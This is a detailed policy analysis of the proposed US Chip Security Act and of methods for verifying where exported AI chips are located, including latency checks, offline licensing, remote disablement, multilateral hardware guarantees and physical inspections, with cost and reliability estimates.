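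Foster's account is limited evidence. He is a sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his description. The Act's measures also include inspections and signed statements from companies, which nobody thinks are impossible. Nvidia's representatives may have meant that they could build a latency check, without promising that it would work reliably on millions of chips in other people's buildings. Even so, his account and the Reuters report together greatly weaken the claim that the technology can't be built.

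The criticism that the mechanism is untested is stronger. CSIS notes that the check would need a global network of trusted servers that does not yet exist, and that many data centres have no outside internet connection or only an intermittent one. It adds that big changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, while the 2025 bill allowed 180 days. But Transformer reports that, according to James Petrie, the necessary key is already inside Nvidia's processors, and that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates a rollout could take as little as six months. The June amendment allows a year.

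Reliability matters because even a small error rate can create a lot of work. Suppose the Act covered 5 million exported chips, each chip answered one check a month, and one check in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, such as a network fault. BIS could face 5,000 false alarms a month, or 200 for each of its 25 officials overseas. Repeating the failed checks would clear many of them, and a fault at one site might explain hundreds at once. But nobody has published an error rate from a large and varied set of foreign data centres, so a buyer can't know how often it would have to explain a failed check.

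Trade associations asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, to lead such a review. The Action Fund calls the demand for more study a delaying tactic. As a compromise, Congress could pass the Act and have NIST run a trial in several countries during the year before the requirement takes effect, then publish the results before Commerce finalizes its rule.

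### Evasion, and who pays

Opponents also doubt that the check would catch smugglers. CSIS describes critics who say that smugglers could fake a location with VPNs and proxies, which disguise a computer's internet address, or with artificial delays. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers a device's self-reported location easy to fake, and timing methods complex and "often unreliable for pinpointing precise locations".

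Much of this doesn't apply to the latency check. A VPN changes the address a reply seems to come from, but it can't make the reply arrive sooner. Adding delay doesn't help a smuggler who needs the chip to look nearer, because it makes the chip look farther away. Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen are about 2,500 km apart, so a round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a genuine reply in 5 milliseconds, that is enough to rule out Shenzhen without knowing the chip's precise coordinates.

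A smuggler's easier option is to let the chip stop responding. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply does not prove diversion. An inspector would then have to ask the operator to switch the chip on or show it, and honest operators would get those requests too.

A correct location can also mislead. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a server in Singapore that might belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company. No location check can tell which. The Act's backers do not claim otherwise, and its sponsors concede in a letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton that "no tool is foolproof". They need only show that the check makes smuggling riskier and that honest buyers will accept the burden.

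Honest buyers would undergo nearly all the checks. By Epoch AI's median estimate, chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 amount to about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share among exported chips must be higher, because the world total includes chips in the United States, but most exported chips are probably where they should be.

The technology itself would cost these buyers very little. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and roughly $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. Spread over 5 million chips that cost about $25,000 each, the higher figure comes to $2.50 a chip.

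Staff time and delay are likely to matter more. CSIS lists audits, plans for handling incidents, and coordination among lawyers, engineers and sales teams. Rudometkin, the server seller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that he did not yet know whether November's licence rule and Nvidia's new policy would slow his business, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". An honest customer who has already passed a background check could raise the same concerns about the Act.

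### What opponents would do instead

Few opponents defend the current level of enforcement. Instead of a mandate, they want better vetting of customers and oversight of resellers, more enforcement staff, and freedom for customers to choose their own monitoring tools.

Vetting stops careless sales but does little against fraud by the seller. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, for allegedly routing $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not named the company. If the allegation is true, someone senior at the seller helped supply the false customer, so the seller's vetting had little chance of exposing it. A later location check would have had a better chance, because the servers would have responded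 from the wrong country or failed to respond.

CSIS proposes monitoring resellers by placing American officials in the countries chips commonly pass through and sharing data with customs authorities in the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Chip designers can also use their commercial power to require monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a reported rule that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. The rule works on companies that want partner status, but a small reseller that buys servers from a distributor may not need it.

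Flynn, CSIS and BIS itself all want BIS to have more staff. Experts raised staffing shortages in export control again in April 2026, with lawmakers and with S&P Global (2026). Congress could both hire more investigators and mandate location checks. New investigators would help with or without a mandate, and they could follow up more of the leads that a location check produced.

CSIS proposes easier purchase conditions for trusted companies that volunteer for verification. Smugglers won't volunteer, but their refusal can help inspectors find them. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 buyers divert chips. If 90% of the honest buyers accept a check and none of the smugglers do, 145 buyers remain outside the scheme. About one in three of them is a smuggler, compared with one in twenty of all buyers, so inspectors could start with that group. A front company could still accept the check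 on some of its chips and send the rest to China, so buyers would have to enrol every chip they own.

A voluntary scheme also depends on the reward for taking part. If buyers can't get a licence without the check, they will see it as compulsory whatever the government calls it. If the reward is too small, honest buyers will stay out too, and the government won't be able to tell from a refusal whether a buyer is honest.

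### How Nvidia's position has changed

In 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after a sale, according to Reuters. By December, it had an optional tool that could help track them. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool existed but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool stopped being optional for foreign neoclouds with the announcement of 30 November 2026. Nvidia describes it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". The company will also keep inspecting chips at customers' sites after delivery and apply the US government's new remote-access rules worldwide. A year before the announcement, Reber had defended monitoring software partly because users could choose whether to use it.

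This weakens the argument about what a mandate signals. A neocloud in Thailand must now accept a location tool from an American company that will help it satisfy American auditors, and it may see little difference between that and a law. The two still differ, because Nvidia can change its policy in a week and its announced requirement covers only foreign neoclouds, not every buyer.

On 3 December, Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling is taking place, reversing what he had said in 2025. He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and said it was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his prepared statement, published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he said that Nvidia did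 not knowingly sell advanced chips to companies that diverted them. That denial matters because of the "knowledge" test in US law.

As far as its public statements show, Nvidia has not endorsed the Chip Security Act. In the November announcement, it supports a law that would put the remote-access rules on a firmer legal basis and says it looks forward to working with Congress on smuggling, but it doesn't ask Congress to require location checks. At the hearing, Scott asked whether the country could trust such companies "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), and he agreed the same day to attach the Act to the defence bill. Nvidia has given no sign of dropping its objection to kill switches, and on that point the June amendment is closer to Nvidia's position than the 2025 bill was.

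## Remote disablement: its uses, its cost in trust, and whether a ban is believable

Some researchers think location checks are not enough and that chips should also enforce limits on their own use. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a 2025 proposal by a member of Congress to combine location checks with boot restrictions, which would keep an unapproved chip from starting up. Foster's planned operating licences could also lead to such limits.

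### What a location check leaves undone

Suppose a location check shows that 1,000 chips have moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. BIS can fine the Malaysian reseller and refuse it further licences, but it can't seize the chips, which still work as well as they did before. If BIS notices after a month and the chips last five years, their new owner still gets 59 months of use.

A smuggled chip that stopped working after that first month would be worth little to its buyer. At the mark-ups Epoch AI reports, a smuggled $25,000 chip sells for up to $50,000. If that $50,000 is spread evenly over five years, one month's use is worth about $830. Buyers who expected the shutdown would pay far less, so smuggling would lose most of its profit even if BIS never caught a smuggler.

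Disablement also counters the easiest way for a smuggler to evade location checks, which is to disconnect the chip. A chip that needs regular permission to run will shut down if it stays disconnected. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, add that automatic enforcement can work on people whom punishment doesn't deter, such as terrorists, and on states powerful enough to resist punishment.

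Remote disablement might also benefit honest buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States could deactivate chips that reached a forbidden country, it would have less reason to extend export controls to the countries they pass through. A Malaysian company, for example, might then find it easier to get chips.

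### How offline licensing works

A smuggler could easily defeat an "off" signal by shielding the chip or keeping it off the internet. Researchers therefore propose a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version of offline licensing. The licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The process has four steps:

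1. The chip starts up, confirms that its maker signed the firmware, and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, carries the regulator's signature, and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before. The last check prevents anyone from using a licence twice.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter. If not, it asks for a new licence and does no computing.
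4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre chip, that lasts just under a week. The chip never has to contact the regulator, because an operator can email the identity numbers and load the licences by hand. This would suit a data centre with no internet connection.

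Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. A chipmaker could then use a firmware update to add it to chips it had already sold. Nvidia's product documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features. O'Gara and colleagues cite a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, through which Intel's customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of their processors.

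The firmware version has several weak points. Someone with expensive equipment could tamper with the circuits, and anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences to every smuggler. Owners could also stockpile licences before a cut-off. A firmware update would do little about chips that smugglers already hold, because they can decline to install it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design for future chips that would be harder to bypass. It would scatter thousands of tiny circuits through each chip. Each circuit would perform a small but essential task, such as routing data, and stop without a current licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Adding 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

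### Geofencing and jointly agreed rules

Geofencing applies the same idea to location, so the chip runs normally only if it can show, usually by a latency check, that it is close enough to a trusted landmark server. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the landmark servers can still stop a particular chip by ignoring its messages. They suggest hiding the chip's identity from the server, or letting the chip use landmarks run by several countries, so that no single government could easily cut it off.

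Their main proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would let several countries agree on the rules that chips enforce. The AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can inspect everything that enters or leaves the chip. This processor holds rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train one AI model, and blocks work that breaks them.

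Any change to the rules would need an update signed by certain key states or a large majority of all participants. The guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and, in some versions, destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct function separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

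A buyer should find rules set jointly less threatening than rules set by the United States alone. If every change needed Malaysia's signature, the United States couldn't use a new rule to shut down a Malaysian data centre on its own. But this would also make FlexHEG less useful for enforcing American export controls, because Malaysia, or China if it took part, could veto a rule designed to keep chips out of Chinese hands.

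FlexHEG is also not ready to use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel. Petrie and colleagues expect the physical security and verification software to take several years. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

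### When a check fails

Engineers call a system fail-open if it keeps working when a check fails, and fail-closed if it stops. A plain latency check is fail-open, because a missed reply only creates a report. Offline licensing and geofencing are fail-closed. FlexHEG could be either, since its owners can set it up to verify claims without enforcing any rules.

| What happens | Fail-open chip | Fail-closed chip |
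|---|---|---|
| One chip fails a check by mistake | Keeps working while the operator explains | May stop until someone clears it |
| The network goes down | Misses checks but keeps working | Stops when its licence runs out |
| The authority loses its signing keys | Keeps working | Stops permanently unless a backup key exists |
| A government withholds approval | Keeps working, though future orders may suffer | Stops when its licence runs out |
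| A smuggler takes the chip | Keeps working | Stops when its licence runs out |

At the same error rate, a mistaken failure can disrupt the operator much more if chips fail closed than if they fail open. If one monthly check in a thousand fails for an innocent reason, as assumed before, the buyer of 4,000 chips has about four failures a month to explain with fail-open chips, whereas with fail-closed chips those four may stop working. A large training run spreads one job over thousands of chips that wait for each other, so one stopped chip can interrupt all of them unless the operator has spares or time to fix the fault.

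Petrie's 2025 paper proposes remedies for these accidents. Licences that last several days give an operator time to restore a connection, or to bring in new licences by satellite or on a storage device. Backup keys kept in different places guard against the loss of a key, which would otherwise disable every chip. But longer licences also help smugglers, because a 30-day licence can keep chips running for almost a month without a connection, whether the operator is honest or a smuggler.

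Accidents are a smaller risk to the buyer than a deliberate shutdown. The data centre in the earlier example would earn $2.5 million a month, so a three-day outage would cost about $250,000 in lost earnings, plus any compensation to customers. A permanent shutdown would cost $200 million, and backup keys would not help if the government that holds them decided to stop issuing licences.

Buyers have more to fear from remote disablement than from a location report, because a shutdown can stop every chip within days, possibly for reasons unrelated to the buyer's conduct. A leaked location can do serious harm, but the business can usually keep running.

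A milder design would leave the chip with some functions. Petrie and colleagues describe "baseline rulesets", which list work a chip may always do, even after its licence expires, such as running in a small cluster or using an AI model that authorities have approved. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model. But it would be hard to make owners update these rulesets, so any loophole might be permanent too.

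Even talk of a shutdown function can draw scrutiny from a foreign regulator. According to CSIS, when a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited American experts' claims that Nvidia's H20 chips, designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked or remotely disabled. The regulator had another reason to raise the alarm, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, but the American claims gave it a convenient argument.

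### The F-35 scare of 2025

Buyers of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, had similar worries in March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. News outlets in several European countries asked whether the United States could also disable its allies' jets. The Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). OPB (2025) reported that Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft" and that Switzerland's defence department called such a device impossible. The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia told OPB that the rumours probably showed a lack of trust even if the switch was a myth.

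These denials addressed only part of the worry. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argued that Washington could badly weaken the jets just by withdrawing the support they depend on.

F-35 orders held up better than the headlines suggested. Canada, which had agreed in 2023 to buy 88 of the jets, said in March 2025 that it was looking at other fighters. By August it had committed money for only 16, but its defence officials were arguing strongly for all 88, and other allies had increased their orders, according to Fortune (2025).

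The comparison with air forces is uncertain because chip buyers differ from them in two ways. An air force commits to a fighter for decades and has few alternatives to a stealth jet, whereas a neocloud buys chips in batches and can place its next order elsewhere, so a smaller fear could lead it to switch. But a chip buyer also depends less on its supplier after the purchase, since an installed chip can run for years with little help from its maker, while an F-35 needs a steady supply of American parts and software.

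A fail-closed licence would remove that advantage and make the chip at least as dependent as the jet. It would also make buyers harder to reassure. The Pentagon could deny that the F-35 had a kill switch, but nobody could honestly deny that a chip with offline licensing has one.

### Whether buyers can believe a promise not to disable

Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches". The company later said that neither it nor outsiders could use its tracking software to disable chips, according to a CNBC report republished by Vietnam Star.

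Both statements may be true, but they describe only the present. Petrie's 2024 design for offline licensing needs only a firmware update on hardware like the H100, so a maker that signs updates can probably add a shutdown function to chips that have none today. In 2021 Nvidia deliberately restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, which Petrie thinks was probably harder to engineer than offline licensing.

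An owner can refuse to install an update, but the maker or the government could apply pressure. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment for future export licences. Once installed, the update may be impossible to undo. Many chips have rollback protection, a counter that stops them from loading older firmware that might contain known security holes, and this could also stop an owner from returning to the last version that had no shutdown function.

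Government policy can change as well. By March 2026, Commerce officials had drafted rules requiring American approval for almost all AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). November's rule is much narrower, but the draft showed buyers how far the department had considered going.

A statutory ban would be the most visible safeguard. Huizenga's amendment stops short of one, since it says only that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch. Its later reviews may also cover any method Commerce considers appropriate for the "prevention of unauthorized use", which could include offline licensing. A real ban would prohibit Commerce from requiring remote disablement under any of its powers, and chipmakers from adding it without the owner's consent. Congress could still repeal the ban, but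 that would take a public vote in both houses, which would probably give buyers more warning than a change in regulations.

Contract terms can't stop the US government from ordering a shutdown, but they can shift some of the buyer's loss to the seller. In the earlier example, the buyer with a better rival supplier left because staying had a $12 million advantage but $15 million in expected costs, including $10 million for a 5% chance of a $200 million shutdown. Suppose Nvidia guaranteed the buyer $100 million, through a bank outside the United States, if firmware Nvidia had signed shut the chips down on anyone's orders. The expected shutdown loss would fall to $5 million and total expected costs to $10 million, which is less than the $12 million advantage, so the buyer would stay.

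If Nvidia put the chance of a shutdown at 1%, it would expect the guarantee to cost $1 million, which is little compared with the $100 million order it would keep. An ordinary warranty would be worth much less to the buyer, because contracts often excuse a company that is obeying a government order.

Owners could also have more control over updates, for example if a chip accepted new firmware only when both its maker and its owner had signed it. Petrie and colleagues considered limiting what future updates may contain, but concluded that this is probably infeasible in early versions because someone would have to define a "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one. They think the best way to protect owners is probably to use the chips mainly for verification and have no mechanism for forcing updates.

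An owner who refuses updates may miss security fixes, and a smuggler could refuse an update that repairs a flaw in the location check. Attestation helps with the second problem because it shows which firmware a chip is running. BIS could treat a chip with outdated firmware as unverified without disabling it.

Another protection is to separate the function that replies to location checks from the chip's compute controls, so that it could sign replies but not change the chip's clock speed, power or memory. A buyer could test this in part by blocking every location check for two months and seeing whether the chips still ran at full speed. This would expose a chip that stops after missing checks, but not a hidden shutdown command that nobody has sent yet. To look for such a command, the buyer would need someone to inspect the source code. A later update could also remove the separation unless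 the maker had built it into the hardware.

Separation and owner control deserve more weight than a ban because they can keep working if the US government changes its policy. They won't eliminate the risk of remote disablement. A chip with no location check already carries some risk if its maker signs the firmware, and a Huawei customer has to trust a company that answers to the Chinese government. A realistic aim is a location check that adds almost nothing to the risk a buyer already accepts.

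### Enforcement without a shutdown

Without remote disablement, diverted chips would keep computing. Smugglers could also hide the chips by disconnecting them and still use them, which would make verification less valuable. How much is lost by letting diverted chips keep computing depends on whether a shutdown would have worked. Petrie designed the 2025 version mainly to resist a private group with perhaps $1 billion to spend, and a Chinese state laboratory could be a stronger opponent.

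Investigation can restore an operator's incentive to keep its chips responding. If the chips stop responding, BIS or Nvidia could ask to see them within two weeks. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start physical inspections now, before chip security improves, and Nvidia already inspects customers' sites. An inspector can discover that chips are missing but can't recover them.

Denying a licence affects a buyer's next order, so it would hurt a neocloud that plans to double in size next year much more than a shell company that meant to buy once and disappear. BIS could limit how many chips a shell company gets by approving a new customer's order in instalments. If it released 500 of 4,000 chips and waited for three months of successful checks before approving more, a shell company that diverted the first batch would get only an eighth of the order. Honest newcomers would also wait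 longer for their chips, so BIS should reserve instalments for customers with no record.

Nvidia could also refuse repairs, firmware fixes and technical help for chips that repeatedly fail their checks. Its reported rule on partner status already works similarly. The end users of smuggled chips probably manage without official support, so this threat would matter more to a cloud company tempted to sell them some of its chips.

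The F-35 dispute suggests that buyers may see withdrawal of support as a slower kill switch. Nvidia could reassure them by stating the grounds for withdrawing support in the contract, giving notice and allowing appeals. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, the company's new compliance chief will report to Huang and the board. The chief could hear those appeals, although buyers might prefer someone outside the company.

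Disablement might still suit customers that American rules would otherwise exclude. Petrie suggested in 2024 that offline licensing could let chipmakers sell to some of them. A shutdown function is less likely to drive these customers away, because they could not otherwise buy American chips.

If Commerce licensed some sales on the condition that the chips could be disabled remotely, other buyers might worry that their chips would have the same function. Commerce should therefore require a separate product for those sales, with firmware signed by its own key. Ordinary chips would reject that firmware, which would give a Norwegian or Malaysian customer some evidence that the licence requirement did not apply to its chips.

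## How much a latency check can show, compared with inspections

A location check that can't disable a chip is only as useful as the information it gives investigators. A latency check measures how long a chip takes to answer, which puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside a data centre, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that faking them can cost as little as $200.

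### One check, step by step

An unsigned technical note that is also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes how a check could run. In outline:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server and proves its identity with a certificate that its maker issued at the factory.
2. The landmark server records the time and sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key. Most AI chips can't manage a network connection themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server passes the messages along, but it must not have access to the key.
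4. The landmark server checks the signature and records when the reply arrived.
5. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because network congestion can only add delay. Other landmark servers can then do the same.

The greatest possible distance between the chip and the landmark server is

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* the time for the round trip. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round trip allows for about 100 km of distance. The absolute limit, set by the speed of light in a vacuum, is 150 km.

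Suppose a neocloud declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there gets the chip's reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 km of the server. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, or 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum. The check therefore rules out China, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, since parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are also within 200 km.

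The same reply would be much less useful in Hanoi, which is only a little over 100 km from the Chinese border. A 200 km circle around Hanoi includes a strip of southern China. To rule out that strip, the reply would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond, and ordinary network delay alone could easily take that long. In an example from IVPN, a provider of virtual private networks, a router on the writer's own local network took 0.3 milliseconds to reply, which at the speed of light would allow for a distance of 45 km.

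What matters is how far the landmark server is from the nearest forbidden territory:

| Landmark server | Approximate distance to nearest point in China | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 ms |
| Hanoi | A little over 100 km | Just over 1 ms |

These limits get tighter if the rule also covers other countries under a US arms embargo. Dubai, for example, is far from China but only about 150 km from Iran.

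### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A fast reply to a latency check can show that a chip is near the server, because distance sets a minimum response time. Many other things can also delay a signal, so a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is. If a chip takes 30 milliseconds to answer the server in Singapore, it might be in Shenzhen, in Jakarta, or in the next building behind a congested link.

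To show that the chip has left Singapore, the verifier would need a fast reply to a landmark server somewhere else. If a server in Hong Kong got a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip would be within 300 km of Hong Kong and could not be in Singapore. Without that kind of evidence, BIS should ask questions about a slow reply but not impose a fine for it.

The verifier also doesn't need to know exactly where an honest buyer's chips are. IAPS thinks that locating a chip anywhere in the world needs more research, but that a narrower check, showing only that a chip is not in a restricted country, is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. For the Singapore data centre, the verifier could record only that the reply arrived within 20 milliseconds and discard the exact time. The buyer would then reveal little more than that its chips are outside China.

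Using several landmark servers locates a chip more precisely, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. The extra precision helps with verification near a border, but it also reveals more about which city or site holds the chips. A buyer in Singapore has good reason to refuse it, since one nearby server is enough to rule out China. A buyer in Hanoi, which is much closer to China, may have to accept it or offer some other proof.

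### How accurate the estimates are

Signals rarely take the shortest route, so the physical limit usually overstates how far away a chip is. Engineers can get a closer estimate by having landmark servers time messages to each other over known distances. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests fitting a curve to these measurements so that about 95% of the known distances fall below the estimated maximum.

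About one measurement in 20 would therefore come from farther away than the curve's maximum distance. If the reply is genuine, the chip is never farther away than the physical limit. A regulator could use the physical limit to clear chips and the calibrated estimate only to decide which remaining cases look most suspicious.

IAPS puts the precision of timing methods at between about 10 km and 1,000 km. The technical note cites research that located computers to within 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmark servers, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450. The note describes the 100 km as a median error, so half the estimates were worse.

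Europe and the United States are fairly easy places to run such a test, and neither is where the US government worries most about diversion. The note warns that in countries with less developed networks, internet providers may send domestic traffic through another country and back. A chip in one Vietnamese city could then look much farther from a server in the next city than it is. The resulting false alarms wouldn't help smugglers, but honest buyers would have to deal with them. The note recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

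### The prototype and the price

The working H100 prototype described by the Foundation for American Innovation shows that a current chip can sign a reply and that an outside server can time it. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google's cloud servers, so a verifier could probably rent landmark servers from existing data centres. The prototype, which Avellar and Grunewald call "rudimentary", doesn't show how well the check would work on thousands of chips behind a foreign data centre's firewalls.

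Nvidia's tool also times replies to servers that the company runs. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Older chips may be harder to include. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, points out that some controlled chips lack a secure enclave, the protected area that holds a chip's identity keys.

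According to the critique, CSET's September 2026 report compares three places to add the signing function. Software is the cheapest and least secure. New hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise, which R Street Institute considers the least bad option. R Street argues that connecting the enclave to a network would defeat the enclave's purpose of keeping data safe from everyone outside it. That seems too strong, because chips with this feature already answer outside requests to prove their identity, though the extra code could still contain bugs.

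Cost estimates depend mostly on how many landmark servers the system needs. IAPS thought a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimate given earlier was $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers alone. At $25,000 a server per year, $1 million would rent only 13 servers for three years and leave almost nothing for writing the code, so IAPS must have assumed a small or much cheaper network.

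CSET estimates that location verification would need 39 to 500 servers, according to R Street Institute. At about $25,000 per server a year, they would cost between about $1 million and $12.5 million a year. CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial".

Following up failed checks could easily cost as much as the servers. In the earlier example, 5 million chips produced 5,000 false alarms a month. If each took two hours to resolve, at $75 an hour, this would cost $9 million a year. Buyers would do much of that work, so they have a direct interest in how often the check produces false alarms.

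### What the check can miss

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection, so the check doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, because Transformer reports that investigations have found smuggling typically happens in transit. US authorities have partly closed the gap by hiding tracking devices in selected shipments they consider high-risk, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a buyer who found a hidden device would probably trust the supplier less than a buyer who had agreed to an open check.

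It would help to set a deadline for each chip's first reply, say 60 days after delivery. If a shipment went straight on to China, investigators would then have a lead after two months, although the chips would already be gone. Data centres often open late, so honest buyers would need a simple way to extend the deadline, perhaps by showing an inspector the unopened crates.

Chips can also go offline after installation, for repairs or because the owner has no work for them. The technical note proposes that owners report when they resell or retire a chip. BIS could then concentrate on chips that stop replying without explanation.

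A reply's value as evidence depends on the chip having sent it itself, without another machine relaying it from elsewhere, and on nobody else having a copy of the chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead, and their method correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. Nobody yet knows whether it would work as well on millions of nearly identical chips.

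The landmark servers must also be trustworthy, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues' *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a method that combines signed measurements from many servers and gives a sound answer even if some of them are compromised. The method fails if one dishonest party controls all the servers, so buyers and regulators will both care who runs the network.

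IAPS expects that timing checks and a central chip register would make large-scale deception impractical for almost anyone except a state. That would include most private smugglers, but some of those taking chips to China could have help from its government, which wants computing power. CSET expects location verification to improve enforcement, but thinks its shortcomings limit its value and have received too little attention. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, says the extra costs would deter some smugglers but calls the exact size of the effect "unknowable".

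### How inspections compare

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to verify a chip's location by how effective they are and how much access the buyer must give:

| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | An auditor traces a sample of chips through contracts and shipping records | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | An inspector visits the data centre and checks the chips | High | Invasive |
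| Fixed cameras | An auditor watches live video from cameras installed at the site | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera through the site and follow an auditor's instructions | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random returns | The owner must send in chips chosen by serial number at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Latency check | A landmark server times the chip's signed reply | High | Not invasive |

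The latency check gets the best rating in both columns, but there are two reasons to treat those ratings with caution. IAPS, where Grunewald works, developed the proposal for latency checks on AI chips, and its researchers may be inclined to see its merits. Also, "not invasive" describes access to the building and the chips, and a buyer who worries about what else the firmware might do could find an inspector's visit less troubling.

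Document checks are cheap and disturb the buyer least. Avellar and Grunewald think software could do much of the reading. But companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership structures. These checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to barred customers.

Inspecting by video saves the inspector a journey, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist. Auditors can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, using cameras that sign their own footage, and placing each camera in view of another. Permanent cameras inside a data centre may bother a buyer more than their rating suggests, especially if the buyer has promised its own customers privacy.

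Under random returns, BIS would choose serial numbers from a register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Because the deadline is short, chips that arrive on time were probably already in the country.

A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a fifth of a site's 4,000 chips were missing, a request for 14 chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 2% were missing, BIS would have to request nearly 150 chips for the same chance.

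Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to the work data centres already do, because operators routinely replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 4,000 chips would replace 18 a year. Returning 14 more would be a substantial increase for that site, although each buyer would return only a few if BIS spread its requests over many buyers. Some foreign companies would also dislike sending a $25,000 chip to an American embassy, even if they got it back quickly.

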